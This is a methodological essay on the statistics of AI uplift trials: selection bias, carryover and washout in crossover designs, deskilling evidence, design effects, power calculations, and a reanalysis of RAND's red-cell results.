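METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the results, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

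Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the true benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped at all.

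Randomization cannot correct this selection, which happens before random assignment. A biology trial with set tasks avoids part of the problem, since participants can't hold back the tasks on which they would most miss AI. Researchers running any crossover trial still have to find people willing to work without AI for part of the time. In a parallel-group trial, only half the participants have to work without AI, but they must do so throughout, and METR expects that to put off even more developers.

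Shorter, better-paid sessions might persuade more people to accept the search condition. Another option is to drop that condition and compare two AI models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same programming task with eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, but a trial like this can only measure what a newer model adds over an older one, not what either adds over search.

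## Learning and carryover between conditions

The crossover calculations so far leave out carryover, which is hard to rule out with AI. People may learn from a model or come to depend on it, and either could still affect how they perform the next day, when they have only a search engine.

### Practice and carryover

Practice effects cancel out in a crossover because they raise second-day scores equally in both orders. Carryover depends on which condition came first, and it distorts the result if one order produces more of it than the other. OpenAI's study addressed practice effects by randomizing task order. Carryover between conditions could not arise because no participant switched conditions.

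In drug trials, carryover mostly runs one way, from the drug to the placebo. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug whose effect lasts into the placebo period and makes the placebo seem to work. Patients who take the placebo first have little to carry over. In trials comparing AI with internet search, carryover may run both ways, because people also learn from searching and may use what they learn to ask a model better questions the next day.

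A participant who starts with AI may remember facts the model supplied or learn technical terms that make web searches more productive. Either would raise the later search score. But they may also be used to asking for answers and put less effort into finding them, or resent losing the model and give up early, which would lower the score. Skill at prompting doesn't help in a search session, so it can't distort a two-day crossover, but it can build up when people keep returning to AI, as they did in the Scale AI and SecureBio alternation.

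### Half of the gap

Suppose people average s points with search on the first day, the true effect of AI is to add u points, and practice adds p points on the second day. Suppose also that using AI first adds another a points to the second-day search score, and using search first adds another b points to the second-day AI score.

| Order | Day 1 | Day 2 | AI minus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then search | s + u | s + p + a | u − p − a |
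| Search, then AI | s | s + p + u + b | u + p + b |

The average of the two differences is u − (a − b)/2. The practice effect cancels out, but half of the gap between the two carryover effects remains. The next table adds carryover to the earlier 36-person example, in which the score with search on the first day is 50 points, AI adds 8 and practice adds 6.

| Carryover | AI, then search | Search, then AI | Crossover estimate |
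|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58, then 56 | 50, then 64 | 8 |
| a = 4, b = 1 | 58, then 60 | 50, then 65 | 6.5 |
| a = −4, b = 1 | 58, then 52 | 50, then 65 | 10.5 |
| a = 4, b = 4 | 58, then 60 | 50, then 68 | 8 |

When a is 4 and b is 1, the estimate is 1.5 points too low. AI looks less useful because people learned something from it that they could still use without it. When a is −4, people search worse after a day with AI, and the estimate is 2.5 points too high. The last row has a lot of carryover but no bias, because the amount is the same in both orders.

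Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the same result for trials in which the groups differ in size and the effects differ from person to person. They show that a crossover recovers the true average effect only if average carryover is equal in the two orders, though no participant's carryover has to be zero.

### Unaided work after using AI

No biology trial appears to have measured a or b, but experiments in other fields have tested whether people do better or worse on their own after using AI. Those results are relevant to a, especially its sign.

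The best-known result comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), which reports a trial in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tools or with neither. One tool worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had instructions designed to protect learning and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who had neither tool, those with the ordinary version got 48% higher grades during practice but 17% lower grades once they lost access. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

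The Hechinger Report explains that the researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, so this is causal evidence. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* puts the number of classrooms at only about fifty, which makes the trial less precise than if it had randomized its thousand students individually. The trial also randomized which tool the classrooms used, so it shows that the design of an AI system can determine how much harm remains after students use it.

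*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern within 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The group that had started with GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

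That experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and GPT-5 could help weak participants reach three. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, which screened people with a test before the AI was available. The gap in later performance shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. This second result is more trustworthy, and it still shows that access to AI can lower later performance, but by much less than the first experiment suggested.

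The clearest result on coding skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 software engineers, mostly junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the trial. Assignment was random, so access to AI caused the lower scores, apart from any difference due to chance.

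One randomized experiment found the opposite, and its conditions are the closest to those of an uplift trial. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The rest had ordinary web resources, with Google, Wikipedia and the college library already open on their screens. The students allowed AI scored 0.25 standard deviations (about 6 percentage points) higher on a test taken without outside help. A week later, their lead was 0.27 standard deviations.

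Some of that immediate lead may not be learning, because students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules more often during the test. This suggests another kind of carryover in crossover trials. People who start with AI may be more tempted to use it secretly in the search session, which would raise their search scores and make AI seem to add less.

What people did with the AI might explain why the results conflict. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 44% of students used it to explain difficult concepts and only 16% to draft text. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly used it to get answers, and these people later solved fewer problems than those who had asked for hints (65% against 76%). But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not establish cause. In Liu and colleagues' data, people in the AI group who said they had not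 used it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, a difference that help from the AI can't explain.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction in the literature between what researchers randomized and what participants chose. Another paper, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), includes both. In its logic-puzzle experiment, cheaper AI help led people to ask for more of it. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, but they may simply have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

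These experiments give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Suppose scores in the 36-person example have a standard deviation of 15 points and b is zero. A carryover as large as Contractor and Reyes's immediate gain would put a at about 4, and the crossover estimate of the uplift would be about 6 points instead of 8. A loss as large as the one in the second fractions experiment would put a at −3 and the estimate at 9.5. A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found (0.74 standard deviations) would raise the estimate to about 13.5.

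In a real crossover the effects may be smaller, because participants who lose the AI can still look things up. But the experiments differ on the sign of a, so designers can't assume that carryover makes their estimate too conservative.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes professional skill is weaker than the experimental evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centers. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centers introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did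 without the tool.

The study did not randomize doctors to AI exposure and had no comparison group without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The patients did differ between the periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some distortion probably remains. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found.

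A later Norwegian study did not find this decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. The odds of finding one after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies measured different outcomes and neither had a control group, so they don't settle whether AI causes doctors to lose skill.

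After introducing the AI tool, the Polish centers switched it on for some days and off for others as part of a randomized trial of its benefits. If working with AI did make the doctors less attentive without it (a negative a), they would perform worse on the days without AI than if they had never used it, and the trial would overstate what AI adds.

### Why washout suits drugs better than knowledge

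The standard remedy for carryover in medicine is a washout, a gap between the conditions that lets the effect of the first fade. It works for many drugs because investigators know roughly how fast the body clears them. After five half-lives, about 3% of a drug is left. Even so, drug researchers often neglect this calculation. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviews 36 crossover trials and finds only two in which the washout seemed long enough by this measure.

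Trial designers can't look up a half-life for knowledge to decide how long a washout should be. Contractor and Reyes's students had lost none of their average lead after a week, so a seven-day washout would not have reduced it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), by contrast, 24% of the students who had used ChatGPT could not recall a single line of their own code right after the session, and 41% could not at a later check. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects*, warn that carryover may outlast a washout when the outcome depends on behavior or other processes that don't reverse quickly.

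A washout can make the bias worse. Suppose the 4 points of carryover in the earlier example are 6 points from remembered facts minus 2 from frustration at losing the AI. After a week's washout, the frustration has gone but participants still remember the facts, so a rises from 4 to 6 and the estimate falls from 6.5 to 5.5, further below the true uplift of 8.

Long gaps also cause practical problems. Participants can drop out or use AI at home in the meantime, and a better model can replace the one used in the trial.

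### Designing around carryover

Using a different topic on each day stops most facts from carrying over. If Monday's project is about plants and Tuesday's is about soil, what participants learned from the model on Monday is of little help on Tuesday. Reliance, frustration and better search habits still carry over. In the same example, separate topics would remove the 6 points from facts and leave the 2-point loss from frustration, so a would be −2 and the estimate 9.5. The bias would be in the opposite direction and no smaller.

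Researchers can avoid the problem by analyzing only the first day, as a parallel-group trial. The difference is then 58 − 50 = 8 in every row of the worked example. But the estimate is less precise. When Liu and Zhang reanalyzed a survey experiment with 453 respondents, the uncertainty was more than twice as large with the first period alone as with both. Making up for that would take between four and five times as many people.

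A one-way design has two periods but never takes AI away. Everyone does the first task with search. For the second, a randomly chosen half get AI and the rest keep using search. Both groups start the second task with the same history, and the search-only group shows how much practice alone improves performance. The first score can also be used to measure each person's ability. Because no one has to work without AI after using it, the design avoids the effects of reliance and frustration. But it estimates uplift for people who have already done one such task with search, which may differ from uplift on a first attempt.

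### The two-stage test

For decades, many medical researchers used a statistical test to decide whether carryover was a problem. The usual test adds each person's two scores and compares the average total between the two orders. Without carryover, both orders have the same average total, which is 114 in the worked example. With a = 4 and b = 1, the average total is 118 for people who start with AI and 115 for people who start with search. The difference of 3 equals a − b.

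In the two-stage procedure, analysts first test whether carryover differs between the treatment orders. If the difference is significant, they use only the first period. Otherwise they use both. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* applied this procedure separately to each outcome. The analysis used only the first period for the calculation test, where carryover was significant, and both periods for the letter-cancellation test, where it was not.

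The carryover test is weak because it adds each person's two scores together, which keeps lasting differences between people. A gifted planner, for example, has a high total in either order. The crossover's estimate of the treatment effect is more precise because subtracting one score from the other removes those differences. In the survey that Liu and Zhang reanalyzed, the first period alone could reliably detect a treatment effect of 0.20 points, while the carryover test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.34 points. They conclude that a study large enough for a reliable carryover test would usually have been large enough to need only the first period.

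A significant result is also ambiguous, because the totals would differ even without carryover if AI helped more with a second task than with a first, or if chance had put better planners in one group. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* points out that the data from a two-period crossover can't identify carryover without further assumptions. In its simulations, adding carryover to the statistical model gave no more power than comparing the groups in the first period.

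In 1989 P. R. Freeman showed that the procedure is misleading even when carryover is equal in the two orders. Its confidence intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, and much less often when there is a carryover gap. This happens because the test compares the second-period difference with the first-period difference. A freak result in the first period makes the test more likely to detect "carryover", and the analyst then reports that freak result by itself. Using figures based on the same survey, Liu and Zhang calculate that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect 92% of the time with no gap and only 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

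Stephen Senn, a statistician who wrote a standard textbook on crossover trials, has long argued that researchers should not test for carryover. Senn recommends that they use what they know about the treatment to choose a long enough washout, then analyze both periods. If they can't make carryover negligible, Senn says they should pick another design. This is sound advice for drugs, but for AI and search it mostly counts against the crossover, because nobody yet knows how long the effects of using a model last.

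### A carryover test after 28 days

A recent study of medical images shows how much one can infer from a non-significant carryover test. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély had Hungarian high school students judge 50 knee X-rays for signs of arthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without. The order was random and the sessions were 28 days apart. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 51 returned for the second session.

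AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the labels that came with the images. After a panel of radiologists relabeled the images, the gain on the 27 clear cases was 2.4 percentage points and no longer significant in the main analysis. The test for carryover was not significant (p = 0.554).

The students' answers therefore showed no clear sign of unequal carryover. What they had learned may still have lasted through the 28 days, because the test can't detect carryover that is equal in both orders. The test could also have missed a large gap, since it compared only 27 students with 24. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes, using the original labels, suggests that it would have reliably detected only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Half of a nine-point gap is 4.5 points, nearly as large as the whole 4.9-point benefit of AI.

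The dropouts add to the uncertainty. Ten students who started with AI and seven who started without it missed the second session. Baltay and colleagues attribute the absences to illness and scheduling, but if weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the resulting change in the totals could look like carryover or hide it.

Another part of the study's design gives much better evidence. In the AI session, students had to give their own answer for each image before they saw the classifier's. Their accuracy at that point was 60.4%, the same as in the session without AI. Seeing the classifier's answer then led them to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. Carryover between sessions can hardly affect this result, because it compares two answers to the same image in the same session. An uplift trial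 could use the same design by having participants submit a plan based on search and then revise it with AI. It would need a second group that revises without AI, because most plans improve on a second look.

### How much carryover would change the conclusion

Since the test is so weak, Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers explain why they expect carryover to be similar in both orders and report how large a gap would overturn their result. For a significant estimate, the smallest such gap, as a multiple of the estimate, is

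2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the worked example with a = −4 and b = 1, the crossover gives an uplift of 10.5 points. If the standard error is 2 points, t is 5.25 and the formula gives 1.25, so b would have to exceed a by about 13 points before the uplift stopped being significant. The actual gap is 5. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that AI helped, though the estimate still overstates the benefit by 2.5 points.

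Liu and Zhang applied this to eight papers in the social sciences. The estimated carryover gap averaged 35% of the treatment effect, while removing statistical significance would have required a gap of 117% on average. That is reassuring for survey experiments, in which people typically read a few sentences and answer a question, but it provides little evidence about someone who has spent a day or a month working with an AI model. Carryover may also vary between participants. If novices learn new facts from the model and experts don't, a single average gap describes neither group, which is why Ren and colleagues recommend modeling subgroups explicitly when those differences matter.

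The formula applies only to significant results, but null results in biosecurity trials need the same scrutiny. Suppose a crossover finds an uplift of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5. If using AI first improved later search scores by 6 points more than using search first improved later AI scores, the corrected estimate would be 4 points, with an interval from 0 to 8.

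## How the unit changes variance and sample size

Crossover designs increase precision but risk carryover. The 36-person example shows how much precision each design offers. The calculation also needs figures for how similar teammates' scores are and how similar one person's scores are on different days.

If individual plans have a standard deviation of 15 points, as before, their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 225. The estimate of uplift also has a variance, which measures how much the estimate would change if the organizers repeated the trial with new people. The square root of this variance is the standard error. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

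### Three designs, 36 people

In the individual design, the average of 18 plans has a variance of 225/18 = 12.5. The estimated uplift is the difference between the two arms' averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 25, and its standard error is 5 points. If the trial found an uplift of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 18.

The same people could instead work in 12 teams of three, with graders scoring each member separately. Teammates' scores tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are, and equals the share of the total variance that lies between teams. With an ICC of 0.3, 67.5 of the total variance of 225 comes from differences between teams and 157.5 from differences between members of the same team. Averaging three teammates' scores divides only the within-team part by three, so a team's average has a variance of 67.5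 + 52.5 = 120. With six teams in each arm, the estimated uplift has a variance of 120/6 + 120/6 = 40.

That is 1.6 times the variance of the individual design. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect, and for groups of m people it is

1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

For teams of three with an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. So 36 people in 12 teams provide as much information as 36/1.6 = 22.5 people working independently.

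The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers who randomize groups to report ICCs, which would help people design later trials. But RAND and Meta graded only joint plans, so an ICC can't be calculated from their results.

If each team writes one joint plan instead, each arm has only six observations, and the variance of the estimated uplift is a third of the variance between team plans. If team plans vary as much as individual ones, the variance of the uplift is 225/3 = 75, and the standard error is 8.7 points. Scoring teammates separately gives the same result when the ICC is 1, meaning all three always get the same score. But team plans may vary less than individual ones. If a joint plan is as good as the average of what its members would have written, the variance of the uplift is 40 again.

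In the crossover, the analyst works with each person's difference between the two conditions. If r is the correlation between a person's score with AI and their score without it, that difference has a variance of 2 × 225 × (1 − r). Averaging over 36 people gives 12.5 × (1 − r), compared with 25 for the individual design. The ratio is

(1 − r)/2.

The variance is divided by two because everyone writes a plan in both conditions, which doubles the data. The factor 1 − r appears because subtracting one of a person's scores from the other removes whatever makes that person consistently good or bad at planning. With r = 0.5, the variance is 6.25 and the standard error is 2.5 points, half the standard error of the individual design.

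Nobody has published r, the correlation between a person's results in the two periods, for a biology uplift trial. In the survey experiment that Liu and Zhang reanalyzed, using only the first period would have required four to five times as many people, which implies that r was between 0.5 and 0.6. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between a person's success at cell culture and at virus production when they planned Active Site's laboratory trial. The correlation will be lower if the two tasks require different skills, or if AI helps some people much more than others.

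Carryover bias can cancel the gain in precision, especially in a large trial. With 36 people and r = 0.5, the crossover has a smaller average squared error than the individual design unless the carryover gap exceeds about 9 points. With 360 people, the limit is about 3 points, because a larger sample shrinks the standard errors but not the bias.

### The same number of hours

Comparing designs with equal numbers of people overstates the crossover's advantage, because a crossover takes two days of each person's time. If the organizers can pay for only 36 person-days, they can run a crossover with 18 people. Its variance is 25 × (1 − r), or 12.5 with r = 0.5. With equal person-days, the crossover's advantage is a factor of 1 − r, so it has no advantage if a person's scores on different days are unrelated.

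Organizers who have 36 people for two days could also have each person write both plans in the same condition and average the two scores. Or they could use the one-way design from the previous section, in which everyone starts with search, chance decides who gets AI on the second day, and the analysis adjusts the second score for the first. With r = 0.5, both alternatives have a variance of 18.75.

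| Design | People | Person-days | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, one plan each | 36 | 36 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Teams of three, members scored separately | 36 | 36 | 40 | 6.3 |
| Teams of three, one joint plan | 36 | 36 | 75 | 8.7 |
| Crossover | 18 | 36 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Crossover | 36 | 72 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Individuals, two plans each in one condition | 36 | 72 | 18.75 | 4.3 |
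| One-way design (search, then AI or search) | 36 | 72 | 18.75 | 4.3 |

With 36 people, the one-way design has three times the crossover's variance, so the organizers would need 108 people in a one-way design to match the crossover's precision.

### From variance to sample size

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) advises them to work out beforehand what effect their sample could detect while controlling both false positives and missed effects.

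*Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI. The next table shows roughly how many people each design needs for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is 6 points in the example.

| Design | People needed, threshold 0.05 | People needed, threshold 0.005 |
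|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 200 | 330 |
| Teams of three, members scored separately (ICC 0.3) | 310 | 530 |
| Teams of three, one joint plan | 590 | 1,000 |
| Crossover (r = 0.5) | 50 | 80 |

These figures apply if AI adds 6 points in every design and joint plans vary as much as individual ones. If AI adds less to a team than to an individual, the team trial needs even more people, four times as many if the effect is half as large.

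*Principles and Guidelines* says that testing whether AI helps one group more than another needs about four times the sample of a test for an overall effect. Each group supplies only half of the data, which doubles the variance of its estimated uplift, and subtracting one uplift from the other doubles the variance again. A trial of individuals that needs 200 people to detect an average uplift of 6 points would need about 800 to detect a 6-point difference in uplift between novices and experts.

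Romero-Severson and colleagues think that power calculations matter less in a descriptive study like theirs, though they agree that a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI. Sample size matters even for pure observation. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake with AI, a trial with five people in the AI arm has a 41% chance of including at least one person who makes it. With 25 people, the chance is 93%.

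### RAND's test, recalculated

RAND published the viability scores of all 12 red cells, so anyone can repeat its main test. The four internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the eight cells with AI averaged 3.30. The variance between cells was 0.34 without AI and 0.99 with it. A Welch test compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally variable. It gives

standard error = √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = 0.46,

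t = −0.22/0.46 = −0.49.

This t-value and the p-value of 0.64 match those that Mouton and colleagues report. The same method reproduces their t-values for LLM A (0.17) and LLM B (−1.29). An ordinary t-test, which assumes equal variances, would have given −0.41 for the main comparison.

RAND's test therefore made no use of the matching of cells by scenario.

RAND did not publish a confidence interval. The Welch test gives a 95% interval from −1.25 to 0.80 points, so the data are compatible with AI either lowering or raising scores.

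A matched analysis averages the scores of the two AI cells in each scenario, then subtracts the internet-only score. The four differences are −0.79, −0.15, −0.77 and 0.81. Their average is again −0.22, but the standard error falls to 0.37 because subtraction removes differences in difficulty between scenarios. Difficulty seems to have affected the scores, since the three red cells in scenario 2 averaged 4.22 and those in scenario 1 averaged 2.69.

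The interval still gets wider because it now depends on only four differences. These leave three degrees of freedom, meaning three independent pieces of information about how much the differences vary. An estimate of variability based on so little could easily be too low, so the interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.24 for the Welch test, which has about 9.5 degrees of freedom. Matching cut the standard error by 18%, but it would have had to cut it by about 30% to make the interval narrower than the Welch interval.

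One compromise is to keep all 12 scores and fit a term for each scenario and each of the three conditions. This leaves six residual degrees of freedom, but assumes that AI has the same effect in every scenario.

| Analysis | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched (Welch) | 0.46 | 9.5 | −1.25 to 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Matched, four differences | 0.37 | 3 | −1.41 to 0.97 | 0.59 |
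| All 12 scores, with scenario terms | 0.44 | 6 | −1.29 to 0.85 | 0.63 |

All three analyses lead to the same conclusion, so ignoring the matching did no harm in RAND's study. With 20 scenarios, ignoring it would have been a mistake, because the multiplier for a matched analysis would be 2.09 and almost all of the reduction in the standard error would go into narrowing the confidence interval.

### What RAND could have detected

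Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point. That is close to the smallest observed difference that would have reached p = 0.05, which was 1.03 points (2.24 standard errors of 0.46). But if the true difference had been 1.03 points, the observed difference would have fallen below that threshold by chance about half the time. A trial with this standard error has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.4 points.

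RAND also writes that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, which is too optimistic. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many cells would reduce it from 0.46 to 0.14, and an observed difference of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.13. That difference would be significant with about 16 times as many cells. For 80% power to detect a true difference of that size, RAND would need about 33 times as many, or roughly 400 cells and 1,200 people. A one-sided test would reach significance with about 11 times as many cells, and RAND may have had such a test in mind, but its published p-values are two-sided.

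The same distinction applies to OpenAI's trial, which OpenAI acknowledges could detect only very large effects. If OpenAI corrected for 50 tests, an observed difference of about 0.9 standard deviations would have been significant, but 80% power required a true effect of about 1.2. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state clearly what an uplift study does and does not have enough power to show. A confidence interval gives readers much of this information by showing which effects are consistent with the data.

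### More answers from the same people

Collecting more data from each unit is often cheaper than recruiting more units. Treating the extra data as if they came from new units, known as pseudo-replication, makes a result look more certain than it is.

Eight experts scored RAND's plans, so the 12 red cells produced 96 expert scores. If the experts had agreed perfectly, an analyst who counted each plan eight times would have calculated a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.46. In a trial where AI made no difference, that analyst would have found a "significant" result about half the time. RAND avoided this mistake by reducing the scores to one viability score per cell.

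Adding judges makes each team's score more accurate but does not reduce the variation between teams. Suppose plan quality has a variance of 0.6 between teams, and a single judge's error has a variance of 0.8. With four independent judges, the average score has a variance of 0.6 + 0.8/4 = 0.8. Doubling the number of judges lowers it to 0.7. Keeping four judges and doubling the number of teams has the same effect on the trial as lowering the variance to 0.4. Mouton and colleagues suggest dividing the two criteria, biological and operational feasibility, into finer ones to make the assessment more sensitive. That could reduce scoring error, but it would not reduce the variation between teams.

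The design effect for repeated answers from one person is calculated as it is for teammates, with the person as the group. OpenAI's participants each did five tasks. If the correlation between a person's scores was 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 500 answers gave about as much information as 227 independent ones. The sound way to use them is to average each person's five scores. That average would have 44% of the variance of a single score, which helps to explain why a test of total accuracy could be significant when the tests of separate tasks were not.

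The problem takes a different form in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where ten people alternated between AI and search over about 390 answers. Alternation removes differences in general ability, but not differences in how much AI helps each person. If that benefit has a standard deviation of τ across people, and single answers vary around a person's average with a standard deviation of σ, then P people giving n answers each, half in each condition, produce an estimated uplift with a variance of

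τ²/P + 4σ²/(P × n).

Only the second term shrinks when people answer more questions. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 40, a realistic value for questions that people usually get wrong. Ten people answering 39 questions each then give a standard error of 5.1 points. Asking the same people ten times as many questions would lower it to 3.4, and no number of questions could bring it below 3.2. Recruiting 100 people to answer 39 questions each would lower it to 1.6.

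### What mixed models repair

A mixed model handles repeated answers by giving each person their own terms in the equation. Zhang and colleagues spell one out for their analysis of what participants wrote. In simplified form it is

y = μ + u + s × AI + v + e,

where μ is the average for that task set and condition, u is how far the person is generally above or below average, s is how much more or less than average AI changes that person's result, v is the effect of the question and e is everything left over. "AI" is 1 in the AI condition and 0 otherwise. The term u stops 39 answers from one gifted person from counting as evidence about 39 gifted people. The term s does the same for someone who is unusually good at using AI.

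For an estimate of uplift, s is the more important of the two and the harder to estimate. When the full model failed to converge, Zhang and colleagues refitted it without s, which is equivalent to assuming that AI affects everyone equally (τ = 0 in the formula above). In the illustration, that assumption would reduce the calculated standard error from 5.1 to 4.1 points and make the interval about a fifth too narrow.

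Ten participants provide little information about how much people vary, even if the model keeps s. If their benefits had an estimated standard deviation of 10 points, the true figure among novices could plausibly be from 7 to 18. Zhang and colleagues also calculated intervals for this analysis from a normal distribution, which uses a multiplier of 1.96. Where differences among ten people are the main source of uncertainty, the multiplier should be about 2.26, which makes the intervals about 15% wider. They do not specify the model behind their main result, the odds ratio of 4.16, so these criticisms may not apply to it. Its interval is far enough from 1 that widening it by 15% would not change the conclusion that AI helped.

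The inclusion rules for the writing analysis are puzzling because, taken literally, they would have excluded every task set. According to the paper, the analysis included only questions with at least five different contributors, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. But the paper lists one or two participants per question for the short-answer sets, and the longer tasks, with 15 participants each, came in sets of one or three.

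Active Site's trial is much better for measuring how much novices differ, because it had enough people (153). Hong and colleagues fitted four models to the task results, two with a term for each person's skill, and chose among them by cross-validation (testing how well each model predicts data left out of the fit). The four models' pooled estimates were broadly similar.

A mixed model corrects only for the groupings the analyst includes. Active Site's participants shared spaces and sessions, and a model that leaves these out could overstate how much information the trial provides. With four groups of about 38 people, an ICC of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.7, so the 153 participants would provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. An ICC of 0.05 would reduce that to about 53. Either ICC would have little effect in teams of three.

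### Hours behind each observation

The three best-documented biology trials spent very different amounts of time on each independent unit.

| Trial | Independent unit | Person-hours per unit | Units compared | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Cell of three | Up to 240 | 12 | Up to 2,880 |
| OpenAI | Person | About 3 | 100, in two cohorts of 50 | About 310 |
| Active Site | Person | About 148 | 153 | About 22,600 |

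The figure for Active Site is based on an average attendance of 37 four-hour sessions. One RAND cell could use nearly as much time as 80 of OpenAI's participants combined. The total hours available to RAND's cells would have been enough for more than 900 three-hour sessions, though a three-hour session can't test what a team could plan in seven weeks.

Long tasks also don't guarantee informative outcomes. Active Site's main outcome recorded about 148 hours of work as a single yes or no, and the result was no for nearly everyone.

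Biosecurity trials have another reason to limit the number of participants, because each one learns something about biological threats. OpenAI kept its sample small partly for this reason. A team trial with joint plans exposes three people for each observation. A crossover needs fewer people for the same precision, but each of them works on two tasks.

Organizers could combine the two by having whole teams work in both conditions, in random order and on different scenarios. No published biology uplift trial appears to have done this. In the 36-person example, if a team's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall from 75 to 18.75. The 12 teams would then give a more precise estimate than 36 individuals who each write one plan, although the two trials would estimate different things. RAND's cells varied in diligence and commitment as well as in skill. A team crossover would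 remove this variation if those traits lasted from one exercise to the next.

A crossover would require a second seven-week exercise for every cell, with up to 5,760 person-hours in all. For the same hours, RAND could have run 24 cells once each. The crossover's variance would be 1 − r times that of the 24-cell trial, or half if r = 0.5, and the crossover would need 36 people instead of 72. But a team that has spent seven weeks with a model may also have settled into a way of dividing up the work, which it could carry into the search condition.

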